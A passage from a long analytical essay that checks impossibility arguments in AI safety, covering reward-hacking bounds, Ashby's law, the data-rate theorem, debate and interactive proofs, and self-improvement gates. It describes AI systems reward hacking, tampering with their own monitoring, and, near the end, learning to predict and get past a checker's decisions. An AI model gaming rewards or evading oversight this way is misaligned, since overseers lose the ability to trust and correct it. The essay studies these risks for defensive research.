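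A particular model's penalty may be smaller than the limit, so the PAC-Bayes bound can still be useful when calculated directly, but it doesn't show that any system can reach Cao's floor. In the worked example, we know that the loss is at least 0.70 but not whether the best achievable loss is 0.71 or 0.99. As the raters in that example show, the best achievable loss depends on how people use the 5 bits, which C doesn't describe.

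### Limited computing power and rare events

Nayebi's algorithm assumes that agents can calculate their exact expectations. For agents with limited computing power, Nayebi replaces the calculation with random samples. Each agent simulates what the others might believe by drawing possible situations, then drawing further situations within each of those, which forms a branching tree. If each branch splits B ways, the bound on the running time includes a factor of about

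$$B^{N^2D}.$$

B must be at least 80 even for a tolerance of 0.5. With two agents and only 10 states, the factor is already 80<sup>40</sup>, or about 10<sup>76</sup>.

This is an upper bound on the time that one protocol takes, so it can't show that agreement is slow. Nayebi gives an example with two agents, one objective, a common prior and very loose tolerances, for which the bound has about 19 trillion digits. In the 2025 version, the example had only one possible state of the world, and the bound had about 26 billion digits. Two agents who know this have nothing to disagree about, and each can find the score with a single evaluation, so the huge number comes from the method of proof.

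A separate theorem does give a lower bound, but only for these sampling trees. For any such protocol, there is a case in which two agents' starting beliefs differ by ν and the protocol must take on the order of 1/ν samples before the first message. If the agents disagree only about an event that happens once in a million times, for example, random sampling takes about a million draws to find it. Nayebi then makes the event so rare that ν is about e<sup>−D</sup>, which makes the number of samples grow exponentially with the number of states.

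With 100 states, that means an event with a probability of around 10<sup>−44</sup>, and about 10<sup>43</sup> samples. But scores run from 0 to 1, so a disagreement about such an event changes the expected score by at most about 10<sup>−44</sup>. The agents' initial estimates already match to within any tolerance people would use. The event matters only if designers weight it separately, for example by making "what happens in an emergency" its own objective. Nayebi notes that the framework can model rare events as well as averages.

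Nayebi concludes from these results that "reward hacking is globally inevitable". Reward hacking usually means that a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend, such as a cleaning robot that hides the dirt. "Globally" means across all possible states rather than a chosen subset. The theorem supports the claim that limited sampling leaves some rare states unchecked in the hardest cases. It doesn't include a system that searches for such states to exploit them.

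An argument from unchecked states to reward hacking needs three more premises: at least one unchecked state gives an undeserved high score, the system can reach that state, and the system's training or planning leads it there. These premises are often plausible for a capable system under strong pressure to score well, but they are claims about particular systems and need evidence from outside the theorem.

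The sampling bound also doesn't cover people who can name a danger. A lawyer who worries that someone might impersonate a client can describe that situation and check how the assistant responds. Picking out one of 100 states takes only 7 bits, compared with 10<sup>43</sup> random samples. Nayebi similarly advises designers to concentrate on the parts of the state space that matter most for safety, including through adversarial sampling, which deliberately looks for failures.

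Random testing remains necessary for dangers that nobody has thought of, and for these the estimate of about 1/ν trials is realistic. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in a billion uses, testers need about three billion random trials. A service with a billion uses a day would probably encounter the same failure within its first three days.

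## Checking claims that a weaker controller cannot govern a stronger system

Even if a system has learned what people want, someone or something has to keep it acting accordingly. Some arguments hold that a controller cannot do this if it is simpler than the system it controls, whether the controller is a person, a smaller AI system or a safety mechanism inside the machine. These arguments often rest on a law from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. The law is sound, but it limits controllers much less than popular versions of it suggest.

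### Ashby's law of requisite variety

W. Ross Ashby derived the law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) from a game based on a table of outcomes. A disturbance determines the row, a regulator sees the row and picks a column, and the entry where they meet is the outcome. The regulator tries to keep the number of different outcomes as small as possible. Ashby assumes that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so a regulator that always picks the same column gets a different outcome for every disturbance.

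Suppose there are 9 possible disturbances and 3 possible moves. The regulator can get the same outcome in at most 3 rows, one for each column, so the 9 rows produce at least 3 outcomes. If variety is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possibilities, the general rule is

$$V_{\text{outcomes}} \ge V_{\text{disturbances}} - V_{\text{moves}}.$$

A regulator therefore cannot remove more variety from the outcomes than it has in its own moves. Ashby remarks that the law "owes nothing to experiment", because it concerns how entries can be arranged in a table, so no invention can get around it. But we have to observe a real system to know whether its table meets the assumption about columns.

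Many tables don't meet this condition, because they repeat outcomes within a column. If each outcome can appear up to k times in a column, Ashby's extended version of the law lowers the minimum by log₂ k bits. With k = 3 in the example above, the minimum falls to a single outcome. In one of the book's exercises, a butler doesn't know which of three guests is coming. Two of them drink sherry and the third drinks gin, so he needs only two bottles.

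In *The Law of Requisite Variety* (Principia Cybernetica Web), Heylighen and Joslyn warn that a popular version of the law, which requires the controller to have at least as much variety as the disturbances, "does not hold in general" because it leaves out this term. Their example is a bacterium that can only speed up or slow down its random movements, yet usually finds food and avoids poison in a complicated environment.

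### Which variety has to be matched

A controller has to deal only with variety that would otherwise affect the outcome, and designers can often block much of that in advance. Ashby compares a tortoise, whose shell stops many kinds of bites and blows without any information about them, with a fencer, who has to watch an opponent's every move. For the law firm's email assistant, a rule that attachments can go only to listed addresses works like the shell. It keeps attached files from reaching unlisted outsiders however the email is worded, but it doesn't stop the assistant from revealing secrets in the text of a message.

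The disturbances may also have less variety than they seem to. Ashby describes a heated water bath that a draught may cool, sunshine may warm, or a cold object may disturb. A series of 400 such events has 3<sup>400</sup> possible sequences, or about 10<sup>191</sup>, but a machine with three rules can respond correctly to all of them. Ashby accepts that a regulator with too little capacity has to leave something uncontrolled, so an economist may have to choose which problems to neglect. But he adds that finding a pattern in the disturbances can make an impossible task possible.

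*One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* (dr s, 2023) shows that a single bit of information can sometimes remove many bits of uncertainty. Suppose a storm hits a house from the east or the west, with even odds, in one of 2<sup>100</sup> equally likely patterns. The owner can close the shutters on only one side. The house stays calm if that is the side the storm hits, and otherwise the whole pattern gets in. If the owner guesses, the condition of the house has 51 bits of entropy, with 1 bit for whether the guess was correct and an average of 50 bits for the pattern, since its 100 bits get in half the time. If the owner knows which side the storm will hit, the entropy is zero.

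The guide *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* (2025) explains the Touchette-Lloyd theorem, which limits how much entropy a controller can remove from a system. The limit is the most entropy that a blind action could remove under the most favourable starting conditions, plus the information the controller's action carries about the system's state. Here the shutters account for 100 bits and the owner's information about the storm adds one, so the limit is 101 bits, which is the storm's entire entropy.

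### What the good regulator theorem proves

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) proves that the simplest optimal regulator takes one fixed action in each state of the system, though the result sounds as if it requires a controller to contain a copy of whatever it controls. A regulator is optimal here if the outcomes have the lowest possible entropy. If a regulator sometimes caused outcome A and sometimes outcome B in the same state, it could make outcomes more predictable by always causing, in that state, whichever of the two is more common overall, so it would not be optimal. Each state must therefore lead to one outcome, and one fixed action per state is enough to produce it.

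Conant and Ashby call this regulator a model because its action is a function of the system's state. But if the same action is best in every state, a regulator that always takes it counts as a model, even though it contains no information about the system. John Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that a regulator that merely copies the state also counts, and that the proof assumes perfect knowledge of the state.

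The theorem also covers only optimal regulators, and Conant and Ashby accept that some optimal regulators are not models, though they consider such regulators unnecessarily complex. Low entropy does not mean a good outcome, since a thermostat that keeps a bedroom at exactly 60 °C is an optimal regulator by this definition.

Under stricter conditions, Wentworth proves the stronger result that what a regulator stores is equivalent to a full probability distribution over the relevant state of the system. The regulator must make the best possible decisions, receive information in stages and store as little of it as it can. The decisions it could face must also vary so much with later information that any difference in what it should believe affects at least one of them. A controller with a narrow job doesn't meet this last condition. For example, a controller that only checks an email's address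 against a list doesn't need to remember anything about the email's contents.

### The data-rate theorem

Control theory has an exact version of the idea that a controller needs enough information. Suppose an error x is multiplied by a at every step, a disturbance w adds to it, and the controller subtracts a correction u:

$$x_{n+1} = a x_n + w_n - u_n.$$

The controller can't observe the error directly, but a sensor sends it R bits per step. As Minero, Franceschetti and colleagues (2009), in *Data Rate Theorem for Stabilization Over Time-Varying Feedback Channels*, state the theorem, the controller can stabilise an unstable system of this kind if and only if

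$$R > \log_2 |a|.$$

It therefore needs more than 1 bit per step if errors double, and more than 3 bits if they grow eightfold.

Suppose the controller knows that the error lies within a certain interval. A message of *R* bits can identify which of 2<sup>*R*</sup> equal parts contains the error, and that part then grows by a factor of *a*. With *a* = 8 and *R* = 2, the uncertainty doubles at each step (8/4 = 2), so after ten steps it is 1,024 times as large. With *R* = 4, it halves at each step, apart from any uncertainty added by new disturbances.

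In *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*, Sahai and Mitter give an example with a = 1.5 and disturbances of at most 0.5 in either direction. The sensor reports only whether the error is positive, and the controller subtracts 1.5 if it is and adds 1.5 if it is not. An error between 0 and 2 becomes one between −0.5 and 3.5, and the correction brings it to between −2 and 2. One bit per step is therefore enough to keep the error within 2 forever.

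If the sensor chooses from the same number of messages at every step, that number must be a whole number greater than a. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, prove that the smallest such number (3 for a = 2, 9 for a = 8) is always enough, even when disturbances are occasionally very large.

"Stable" means only that the error stays bounded, and the bound can be large. With M messages and disturbances of at most B, the controller can eventually keep the error within B/(1 − a/M). The table gives this limit for B = 0.5.

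| Growth per step, a | Threshold in bits | Fewest messages | Largest error with the fewest messages | Largest error with 16 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.58 | 2 | 2 | 0.55 |
| 1.99 | 0.99 | 2 | 100 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.57 |
| 8 | 3 | 9 | 4.5 | 1 |

Two messages at a = 1.99 keep the system stable, but they would not satisfy someone who needs the error to stay below 10. A usable capacity argument therefore has to specify the rate at which the controller receives information, the threshold this rate must exceed, and what counts as success, as the data-rate theorem does.

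The threshold depends on how fast errors grow, not on how complex or capable the system is. Suppose a system has a million independent quantities, and errors shrink by themselves in all but two. If, at each step, errors in those two grow by factors of 2 and 8, the controller needs more than 1 + 3 = 4 bits per step. If all errors shrink by themselves, the controller needs no information to keep the system stable.

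The exact threshold also depends on several conditions:

- Disturbances: Sahai and Mitter note that one bit is enough for a = 4, where the formula gives 2, if every disturbance is exactly +1 or −1. The controller then has to learn only which of the two occurred.
- Noise: on a noisy link, ordinary channel capacity may not be enough. A sender can make messages more reliable by taking longer over them, but the error grows in the meantime.
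- Lost messages: suppose errors double at each step and each message can carry unlimited information, but 30% of messages get lost. Each loss multiplies the squared error by 4, and 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, so the average squared error grows without limit. The result of Minero and colleagues implies that losses must stay below 1/a², or 25% here.
- Nonlinear systems: errors may grow at different rates in different states. According to *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019), keeping such a system near a point, keeping it within a region and stabilising it from any starting point are fundamentally different problems.

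In Cao's argument, feedback has to convey what people value, whereas the theorem assumes the target is already known and needs bits only to convey how far the system is from it. To apply the theorem to the email assistant, we would have to choose something measurable, such as the share of emails that break the firm's rules, and find out how fast it grows without correction. If that share grew by 50% a week and the dynamics were roughly linear, the threshold would be 0.58 bits a week. The theorem also assumes that the sensor is accurate. If the system tampers with its own monitoring, that assumption fails, and more capacity would not help.

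### Landry and Ellen's argument

The most ambitious argument of this kind comes from Forrest Landry, a philosopher and systems theorist. Remmelt Ellen presents it in *The Control Problem* (2023). It concerns artificial general intelligence in an unusual sense: machinery that learns, and that maintains and replaces its own parts without any help from people. "Safe" means that this machinery doesn't eventually cause human extinction. In outline:

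1. To keep its effects safe, the machinery has to detect them, predict where they lead, compare them with a standard and correct them, again and again.
2. Its sensors and processors are a small part of a more complex world, so it can track only a tiny share of the effects that its own components have.
3. Some untracked effects help the components that cause them to last or multiply. Those components become more common, whatever anyone intended.
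4. Artificial components need different conditions from people. For example, making silicon chips involves temperatures above 1,400 °C.
5. Over decades to centuries, this selection changes the environment until people can no longer live in it.

The argument's main strength is that it doesn't require the machinery to have harmful goals. Good values at the start wouldn't be enough, because selection acts on what components do, not on what their designers intended. Correction might even make things worse, since it removes the harmful variants it can detect and leaves the others to spread.

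Ellen concludes from this that nobody can guarantee that the risk of extinction stays below any reasonable percentage, and that extinction becomes certain in the long run. Ellen leaves out the formal reasoning to keep the post short, so readers have to judge the steps from their description.

Machinery can't track all its effects, but a thermostat can't track the air molecules in a room either, and it still controls the temperature. The argument leads to extinction only if some untracked effect is dangerous, grows faster than anyone can correct it, and has no barrier to stop it. Ellen gives reasons to expect fast selection, such as the speed of copying software, and reports Landry's estimate that it would cause ecosystem-wide extinction in under 500 years. But the post contains no calculation of how fast harmful effects grow or how fast the machinery can correct them.

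A commenter named Mitchell objected that we could describe toy worlds in which the claims are false. For example, if machines copy themselves exactly, selection has no variants to act on, however complex their surroundings are. Ellen's reply that perfect copies of hardware are infeasible is reasonable, but the argument then depends on how often copying errors occur and how many go uncorrected, and we need to measure both.

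Mitchell also suggested redundant safeguards that would all have to fail at once. If five independent safeguards each fail once in 100 cases, all five fail together once in 10 billion. Ellen replied that this works for systems like aircraft software, where engineers know what has to stay safe, but not for machinery that keeps learning and changing what its parts do. If such a change disabled all five safeguards once in 10,000 cases, they would fail together about a million times more often. Ellen's objection is a good reason to doubt that safeguards are independent, but it doesn't show that they can't be.

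A participant in the discussion *Forrest Landry on Jim Rutt show* argued that an aligned system would notice this danger and deliberately prevent it. Ellen answered that this assumes an ability the argument denies, because no system can track all the physical side effects of its components. But the system may not need to track them all, since it could monitor the conditions that people need, such as breathable air, and act when they start to change, without knowing which component caused the change.

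Conant and Ashby call this error-controlled regulation and consider it inferior, because the error must begin before the regulator can respond. For example, a cow's blood must cool slightly before this kind of reflex warms it. The delay matters little if the change takes centuries but a great deal if it takes minutes. Ellen accepts that machines can measure and control temperature and pressure, but argues that human life depends on innumerable other conditions. Settling whether monitoring could work would require a list of those conditions and an estimate of how quickly each could become lethal.

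The conclusion that extinction becomes certain needs a further premise about how the risk changes over time. A constant risk of one in a billion per year makes extinction nearly certain eventually, but over 500 years it adds up to only one in two million. If the yearly risk halved every year, the total would never exceed two in a billion. Ellen would have to show that the risk can't fall like this. The argument describes a danger worth investigating, but I agree with the reader who told Ellen that its central claim "seems more asserted than proven".

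### When a weak checker is enough

A controller that has to approve a stronger system's work doesn't always need to be able to do that work. Suppose a powerful computer, the prover, multiplies two tables of numbers A and B, each with 10,000 rows and columns, and returns the result C. A weaker computer, the verifier, can check C with a method that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s:

1. The verifier picks a random list r of 10,000 zeros and ones.
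2. It multiplies B by r, then A by the result.
3. It multiplies C by r and compares the two answers.

The answers always match if C is correct and differ at least half the time if it contains any error, so after 20 independent rounds a wrong result gets through less than once in a million. The 20 rounds take about 6 billion multiplications, whereas the standard way of computing C takes a trillion. The prover must not learn the random lists before it commits to C, or it could choose errors that the check would not detect.

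Interactive proofs extend this idea by letting the verifier ask a series of random questions. Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that a fast verifier can check the answer to any question that needs only modest memory to solve (the class PSPACE), if a powerful enough prover responds. One such question is whether a machine with m bits of memory will ever do something forbidden. This doesn't contradict Pérez-Acle's bound on perfect checkers, because the verifier has help from the prover and accepts a tiny chance of error. The prover may still need an impossible amount of time to find the answer.

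Debate applies a similar idea to AI systems. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two systems argue for different answers, and a weaker judge picks the winner. Suppose one debater gives a false total for a million numbers. It must then state a total for each half, and if these add up to the false total, at least one of them is wrong. Its opponent picks a wrong half, and they repeat the process on that half. After about 20 rounds only one number is left, and the judge can look it up. Irving, Christiano and Amodei prove that under ideal play, a judge with limited computing time can settle any question in PSPACE this way.

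These results require a precisely stated question that breaks down into steps the judge can check correctly. Debate also needs an opponent that can find the false step and is willing to expose it. A dishonest debater may be able to make an argument so long and tangled that its opponent can't find the mistake, even though it knows the argument is wrong. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras addressed this problem with a protocol in which an honest debater can win using about as much computation as its opponent, provided that small errors in estimating the steps don't change the final answer much.

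Experiments with language models have given mixed results. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues asked judges questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Debate raised the accuracy of weaker models from 48% to 76%, and that of human judges from 60% to 88%. Kenton and colleagues, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), also found that debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. When the judge had the same information but was a weaker model, debate was sometimes better and sometimes worse than letting the judge answer alone.

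Interactive proofs show that a weaker system can sometimes check a stronger one, but they don't refute Landry and Ellen's argument, because the claim "this machinery will have no lethal side effects over the next century" is not yet precise enough for a verifier to test. Someone would first have to specify the physical conditions that count as lethal and supply a model of the world accurate enough to predict them.

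## Checking steps that rest on fixed points and self-reference

Some systems can run the checker that is supposed to judge them. Fixed-point arguments use this ability to build a system that does the opposite of whatever the checker predicts. This step is short and usually correct. A reader still has to ask whether developers need to handle such a system, and whether the checker must give an exact answer about it.

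### Lawvere's theorem on three states

Lawvere (2006), in *Diagonal Arguments and Cartesian Closed Categories*, a paper first published in 1969, traced famous arguments by Cantor, Russell, Gödel and Tarski to a single theorem. Higuchi (2026), in *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem*, gives a version for ordinary sets. Take a table E with one row and one column for each element of a set A, and with entries from a set B. Each row is then a function from A to B. If every such function appears as a row, then every function g from B to B has a fixed point, an element that g maps to itself. The proof takes three lines:

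1. Let h(x) = g(E(x,x)), which means reading the entry on the diagonal and applying g to it.
2. Since h is a function from A to B, it is some row a, so E(a,x) = h(x) for every x.
3. Setting x = a gives E(a,a) = h(a) = g(E(a,a)), so E(a,a) is a fixed point of g.

Impossibility arguments use the contrapositive of the theorem. For example, if B contains only 0 and 1, and g swaps them, then g has no fixed point, so some function must be missing from the table.

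| | State 0 | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | **0** | 1 | 1 |
| Row 1 | 1 | **1** | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| Swapped diagonal | 1 | 0 | 1 |

There are eight yes-or-no functions on three states and only three rows, so five functions are missing. The diagonal method gives one of them, which differs from row 0 at state 0, from row 1 at state 1 and from row 2 at state 2. Adding it as a fourth row would require a fourth state. There would then be 16 functions, and the new table would also be missing one that the same method would give. Counting is enough to show that a finite table is missing functions, but the diagonal method also works for infinite tables.

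Allowing a third value doesn't solve the problem by itself. In *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points*, Yanofsky gives the example of a sentence that describes itself as false or meaningless. If the sentence is meaningless, its claim is true. In the table, g can turn "true" into "false" and both other values into "true", so again there is no fixed point.

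A complete table is possible if some entries can stay empty. We can number all computer programs and let entry (a,x) be the output of program a on input x. The program that computes each diagonal entry (a,a) and returns a different value is also on the list. Given its own number as input, it has to run itself before it can answer, so it runs forever and its entry stays empty. The contradiction returns only if every entry must have a value, as when a judge must always reach a verdict. An author who uses a diagonal argument therefore has to show that the list is supposed to be complete, that every entry has a value, and that the function that changes the diagonal belongs on the list. Buono's argument about language models fails on expressiveness, because it needs statements that a finite lookup table can't represent.

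### A program that runs its own judge

A program needs access to its own code to contradict a judge's verdict about itself. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem provides this access. Let f be any procedure that always finishes and turns the code of one program into the code of another. The theorem guarantees that some program e behaves identically to f(e), though their code may differ. For example, if programs are numbered and f adds 1 to the number, f changes every number, but some program still behaves exactly like the next one on the list.

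Higuchi's proof builds such a program directly. Let q(x) be the program that runs program x on x's own code, then runs the output as a program on the input given to q(x). Let b be a program that computes f(q(x)) from x. Then q(b) runs b on b's own code, obtains f(q(b)) and runs that program on the input. So q(b) behaves exactly like f(q(b)), and we can take e = q(b).

To show that a judge V fails on some program, let f turn any code e into a program that runs V on e, then misbehaves if V accepts e and behaves well if V rejects it. By the recursion theorem, some program does this with its own code. If V always finishes, it misjudges that program.

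### Theorems that guarantee a fixed point

The name "fixed-point theorem" also covers results showing that something exists, the best known being Brouwer's and Banach's theorems. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, and a space is complete if it has no missing limit points.

| Theorem | Conditions | Conclusion | If a condition fails |
|---|---|---|---|
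| Brouwer | A continuous function maps a non-empty, compact (closed and bounded), convex set in finitely many dimensions into itself | There is at least one fixed point | A quarter turn of a flat ring moves every point, because the ring has a hole and isn't convex |
| Banach | A function maps a non-empty complete space into itself and multiplies every distance by at most some fixed c below 1 | There is exactly one fixed point, and repeating the function leads to it from any start | x + 1/x brings any two numbers above 1 closer together, but by no fixed factor, and it moves all of them |
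| Lawvere, in reverse | Every table entry has a value, and some function moves every value | The table leaves out some function | A complete list of programs exists if some of them may run forever |

An author can't simply derive Brouwer's theorem from Lawvere's. Higuchi notes that attempts to connect the two need further conditions on the spaces involved.

The first two theorems show that self-reference can be harmless. Suppose someone publishes a forecast p of the chance that an AI system will break a rule next month. Its operators read the forecast and take precautions, so the true chance becomes 0.8 − 0.6p. A forecast of 0.5 is then right, and a forecaster who keeps replacing p with the resulting chance will approach 0.5 from any starting point. But if the system always breaks the rule when p is below 0.5 and never does otherwise, no forecast is right, because the true chance is discontinuous,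 jumping from 1 to 0 at p = 0.5.

A fixed point can exist without being reachable. In *Diagonalizing Through the ω-Chain*, Sung (2026) starts with an empty record of a program's run and repeatedly adds whether the program has halted by the next step. The full record is a fixed point because there is nothing left to add, but no machine with a fixed time limit can complete it. A fixed point may also be undesirable. For example, repeated training may converge on a useless system that refuses every request.

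### A gate for self-improvement

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) considers a gate that decides whether an AI agent may replace itself with a modified version. The gate always reaches a decision. It is sound if it accepts only real improvements, and complete if it accepts all of them. In the paper's simplest example, a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 when given 0, and 0 otherwise.

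Let p be an old program that scores 0. The contrary candidate q runs the gate on the proposal to replace p with q, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts and 1 if it rejects. If the gate accepts, q is no improvement, and if the gate rejects, it has rejected an improvement. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this nearly restates Rice's theorem. They checked their main theorems with the proof assistant Lean.

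The second theorem gives the gate an easier task. The gate can read the code of the program that generates proposals, and it only has to pick one improvement whenever the list contains one. The proof uses a list with one contrary candidate, followed by copies of the old program. The contrary candidate outputs 1 only if the gate doesn't pick it, so picking it makes it worthless. If the gate picks a copy or nothing, the gate misses an improvement.

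A developer can usually do without this candidate. A sound gate rejects q, and q then outputs 1 as desired, but a one-line program that always prints 1 does the same job, and the gate can accept it. The theorem would matter more if every program with some valuable ability had to depend on the gate's verdict, but nothing in the proof suggests this.

The gate also doesn't need to judge unlimited behaviour. Moser and colleagues prove that if a program's score counts only its first T steps and the number of proposals is limited, the gate can run every proposal and pick correctly. The contrary candidate runs out of time, as in Pérez-Acle's argument about time limits, and scores 0. Sung similarly argues that a machine limited to T steps can't certify its own last step, while one with more time can. The proof is informal and works only for a checker that must handle every machine, since a programmer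 could write in the right answer for one particular machine.

Moser and colleagues also consider gates that toss coins and gates that consult a person. Coin tosses don't make a gate possible if its chance of error must be at most one third for every proposal, because a program could go through all the possible tosses and adopt the more likely verdict. That program would be an exact gate, which can't exist. The theorems don't cover a gate that consults a person, since it is not just a program that the candidate can run.

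A time limit creates another problem, which involves no self-reference. Suppose an agent has ten tasks and the gate counts only correct answers given within the time limit. Each update makes one answer fast enough to count and another wrong.

| Updates accepted | Correct in time | Correct but too slow | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

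The gate's score rises from 0 to 5 while the number of correct answers falls from 10 to 5. This failure is more relevant to developers than the contrary candidate, because ordinary pressure for speed could cause it. It does no harm if users never wait longer than the gate's time limit, since the slow answers were already useless to them. Moser and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation periodically with a longer limit.

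### Whether safety survives a rewrite

Gumbau Mezquita's result on self-modification concerns a fixed rule that turns each program into its next version. Under certain conditions, no algorithm can determine for every program whether the program and its next version are either both safe or both unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property.

Gumbau Mezquita then concludes that even if we know a program is safe now, no algorithm can determine whether its next version will be. An example in the paper shows that this doesn't follow. In the example, a program counts as safe if it returns an answer for every input, and the rewrite removes its answers to all inputs except 0. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, so anyone who knows that the current version is safe can correctly answer "no" every time. Nobody can determine in general whether the current version is safe, but the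 conclusion assumes we already know that it is.

The conclusion is true for some other rules. Suppose a program is safe if its output for 0 is even, and each new version's output for any number y is the old version's output for y + 1. The next version is then safe exactly when the current version's output for 1 is even. That output may depend on whether some other program halts, so no algorithm can determine in every case whether the next version is safe.

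The same rule provides a counterexample to Gumbau Mezquita's stronger claim that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing. If the first program doubles its input, then given 0 it returns 0, the next version returns 2, the one after that returns 4, and so on. The behaviour never stops changing from version to version, yet a one-line proof shows that every version is safe.

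Developers who choose the update rule, or who reject updates that come without a proof, don't have to answer the question for every program. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that allowing only a fixed set of changes can avoid the theorem, though the system loses some capacity for self-improvement. If each change requires a proof, the system has to forgo safe changes whose proofs are too long.

Another theorem concerns a tower of AI supervisors, each checking the one below. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a supervisor able to audit a general system must be just as general, so the problem reappears at every level. But the theorem also assumes that every supervisor rewrites itself under a rule that can make a safe program unsafe. Developers can freeze a supervisor instead. They would still have to check that it is reliable, but not that it stays reliable through rewrites.

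### From one agent to every agent

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, published in *PNAS Nexus* in April 2026, presents perfect alignment as mathematically unattainable. In the proof, which is in *Supplementary Information of Neurodivergent Influenceability in Agentic AI*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues ask whether an agent's outputs eventually settle as it learns. For any program M, they describe an agent that simulates M, keeps changing its outputs while M runs, and settles on a constant output if M halts. Anyone who could always tell whether such agents settle could therefore solve the halting problem.

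This shows that no single method works for all agents of this kind. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues then extend the result to "any LLM AI agent", meaning any agent built on a large language model. That doesn't follow, because the question can still be answered for some individual agents. For example, an agent that always replies "Hello" has settled. The construction also requires unlimited memory and time, without which the question is decidable.

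Settling down is also different from being aligned. An agent that alternates forever between "Good morning" and "Good day" never settles, but it harms nobody. An agent can also settle on giving the same dangerous advice every time. Developers have to handle harmful agents, and harm is not part of the theorem.

An operator can make every agent in the supplement's construction settle by stopping each simulation after a million steps and keeping the output constant from then on. The operator doesn't need to find out which agents would have settled anyway. This is a counterexample to the supplement's last step, which claims that steering an agent must be impossible for the same reason as predicting it.

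The paper's experiments don't test the theorem. In ten debates on ethical questions, with 1,029 comments in total, some participants tried to change the models' opinions. Proprietary models seldom changed their opinions, which the paper attributes to guardrails. If that is right, it suggests that developers can steer behaviour to some extent. Each debate was limited to 50 comments or 45 minutes, so anyone could learn the outcome by watching to the end.

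The paper recommends a varied population of agents that restrain one another, because of the supposed impossibility of alignment. The supplement adds that if the agents' goals are unrelated, the chance that all of them turn harmful falls exponentially with their number. With five independent agents and a 10% risk for each, that chance is one in 100,000. But the chance that at least one turns harmful is 41%, and the argument doesn't show that the others could stop it.

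### Obstacles that gave way when people asked for less

Researchers have found ways around several self-reference problems by weakening their requirements. One such problem is the Löbian obstacle, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013 in work on tiling agents, or agents that build successors meeting the same standard as themselves. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action is safe, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. To approve the successor without knowing its future actions, the agent has to prove that whatever T proves safe really is safe.

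Löb's theorem blocks this. If T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true", then T can already prove S. A version of T that could prove this conditional for every S would therefore prove every statement, including false ones. One solution is to give each successor a slightly weaker system, which rules out an unlimited chain of equally strong successors. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that T₀'s proofs are reliable, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent using T₁₀₀ can approve a successor using T₉₉, but after a hundred generations the agent uses T₀ and can't approve another successor this way.

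The obstacle also disappears if the agent can prove directly what the successor will do. If a new version of the email assistant can send files only to listed addresses, the old version can prove this from its code, without trusting any proof the new version might find later. But this limits the successor to acting in ways its predecessor foresaw.

Reflective oracles, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015, answer questions about programs that can toss coins and consult the same oracle. A typical question is whether a program will output 1 with a probability above 50%. If the probability is exactly 50%, the oracle may answer at random. Suppose a program queries the oracle about itself, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". If the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, so the probability is exactly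 50% and the random answer is allowed.

A generalisation of Brouwer's theorem guarantees that consistent answers exist for all such programs at once. The tradeoff is that the oracle gives no definite answer at the threshold. It also can't be computed, so engineers can't build one exactly, but it is useful as a theoretical model of agents reasoning about one another.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is computable. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them every day, treating them as prices in a betting market. No trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited loss. One self-referential example is the statement "today's price for this statement is below 50 cents", which pays one dollar if it is true. A trader could profit by buying such statements if they were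 repeatedly priced well below 50 cents, because they would be true, or by selling them if they were repeatedly priced well above, because they would be false. Their prices therefore approach 50 cents.

The logical induction algorithm uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to find each day's prices, which works because traders' orders must vary continuously with the price. The algorithm gives up certainty about unproved statements, has no useful limit on how long its probabilities take to become accurate, and is far too slow to run in practice.

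A checker can instead answer only when it is certain and abstain on hard cases. Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 design, the Gödel machine, rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Moser and colleagues show that a checker that requires such proofs misses infinitely many real improvements. To prove that a new program is better, the checker must also prove that the old one will never succeed, and no such proof exists for some programs that run forever.

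Abstaining avoids the contradiction because it doesn't count as an error. A contrary program can misbehave if the judge accepts it and behave well if the judge rejects it or abstains. If the judge abstains, the program behaves well and the judge has said nothing false. Also requiring the judge to accept every program that behaves well would bring the contradiction back, as happens with Yanofsky's third value.

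### An adversary who looks for the exception

One reply is that a capable AI system might deliberately look for the cases a checker gets wrong, however strange they are. Moser and colleagues take this seriously. Their contrary candidate needs the gate's code, so hiding the code prevents that attack. But a system that sees which of its proposals the gate accepts can gradually learn to predict the gate's decisions, especially if it can also read a reviewer's comments.

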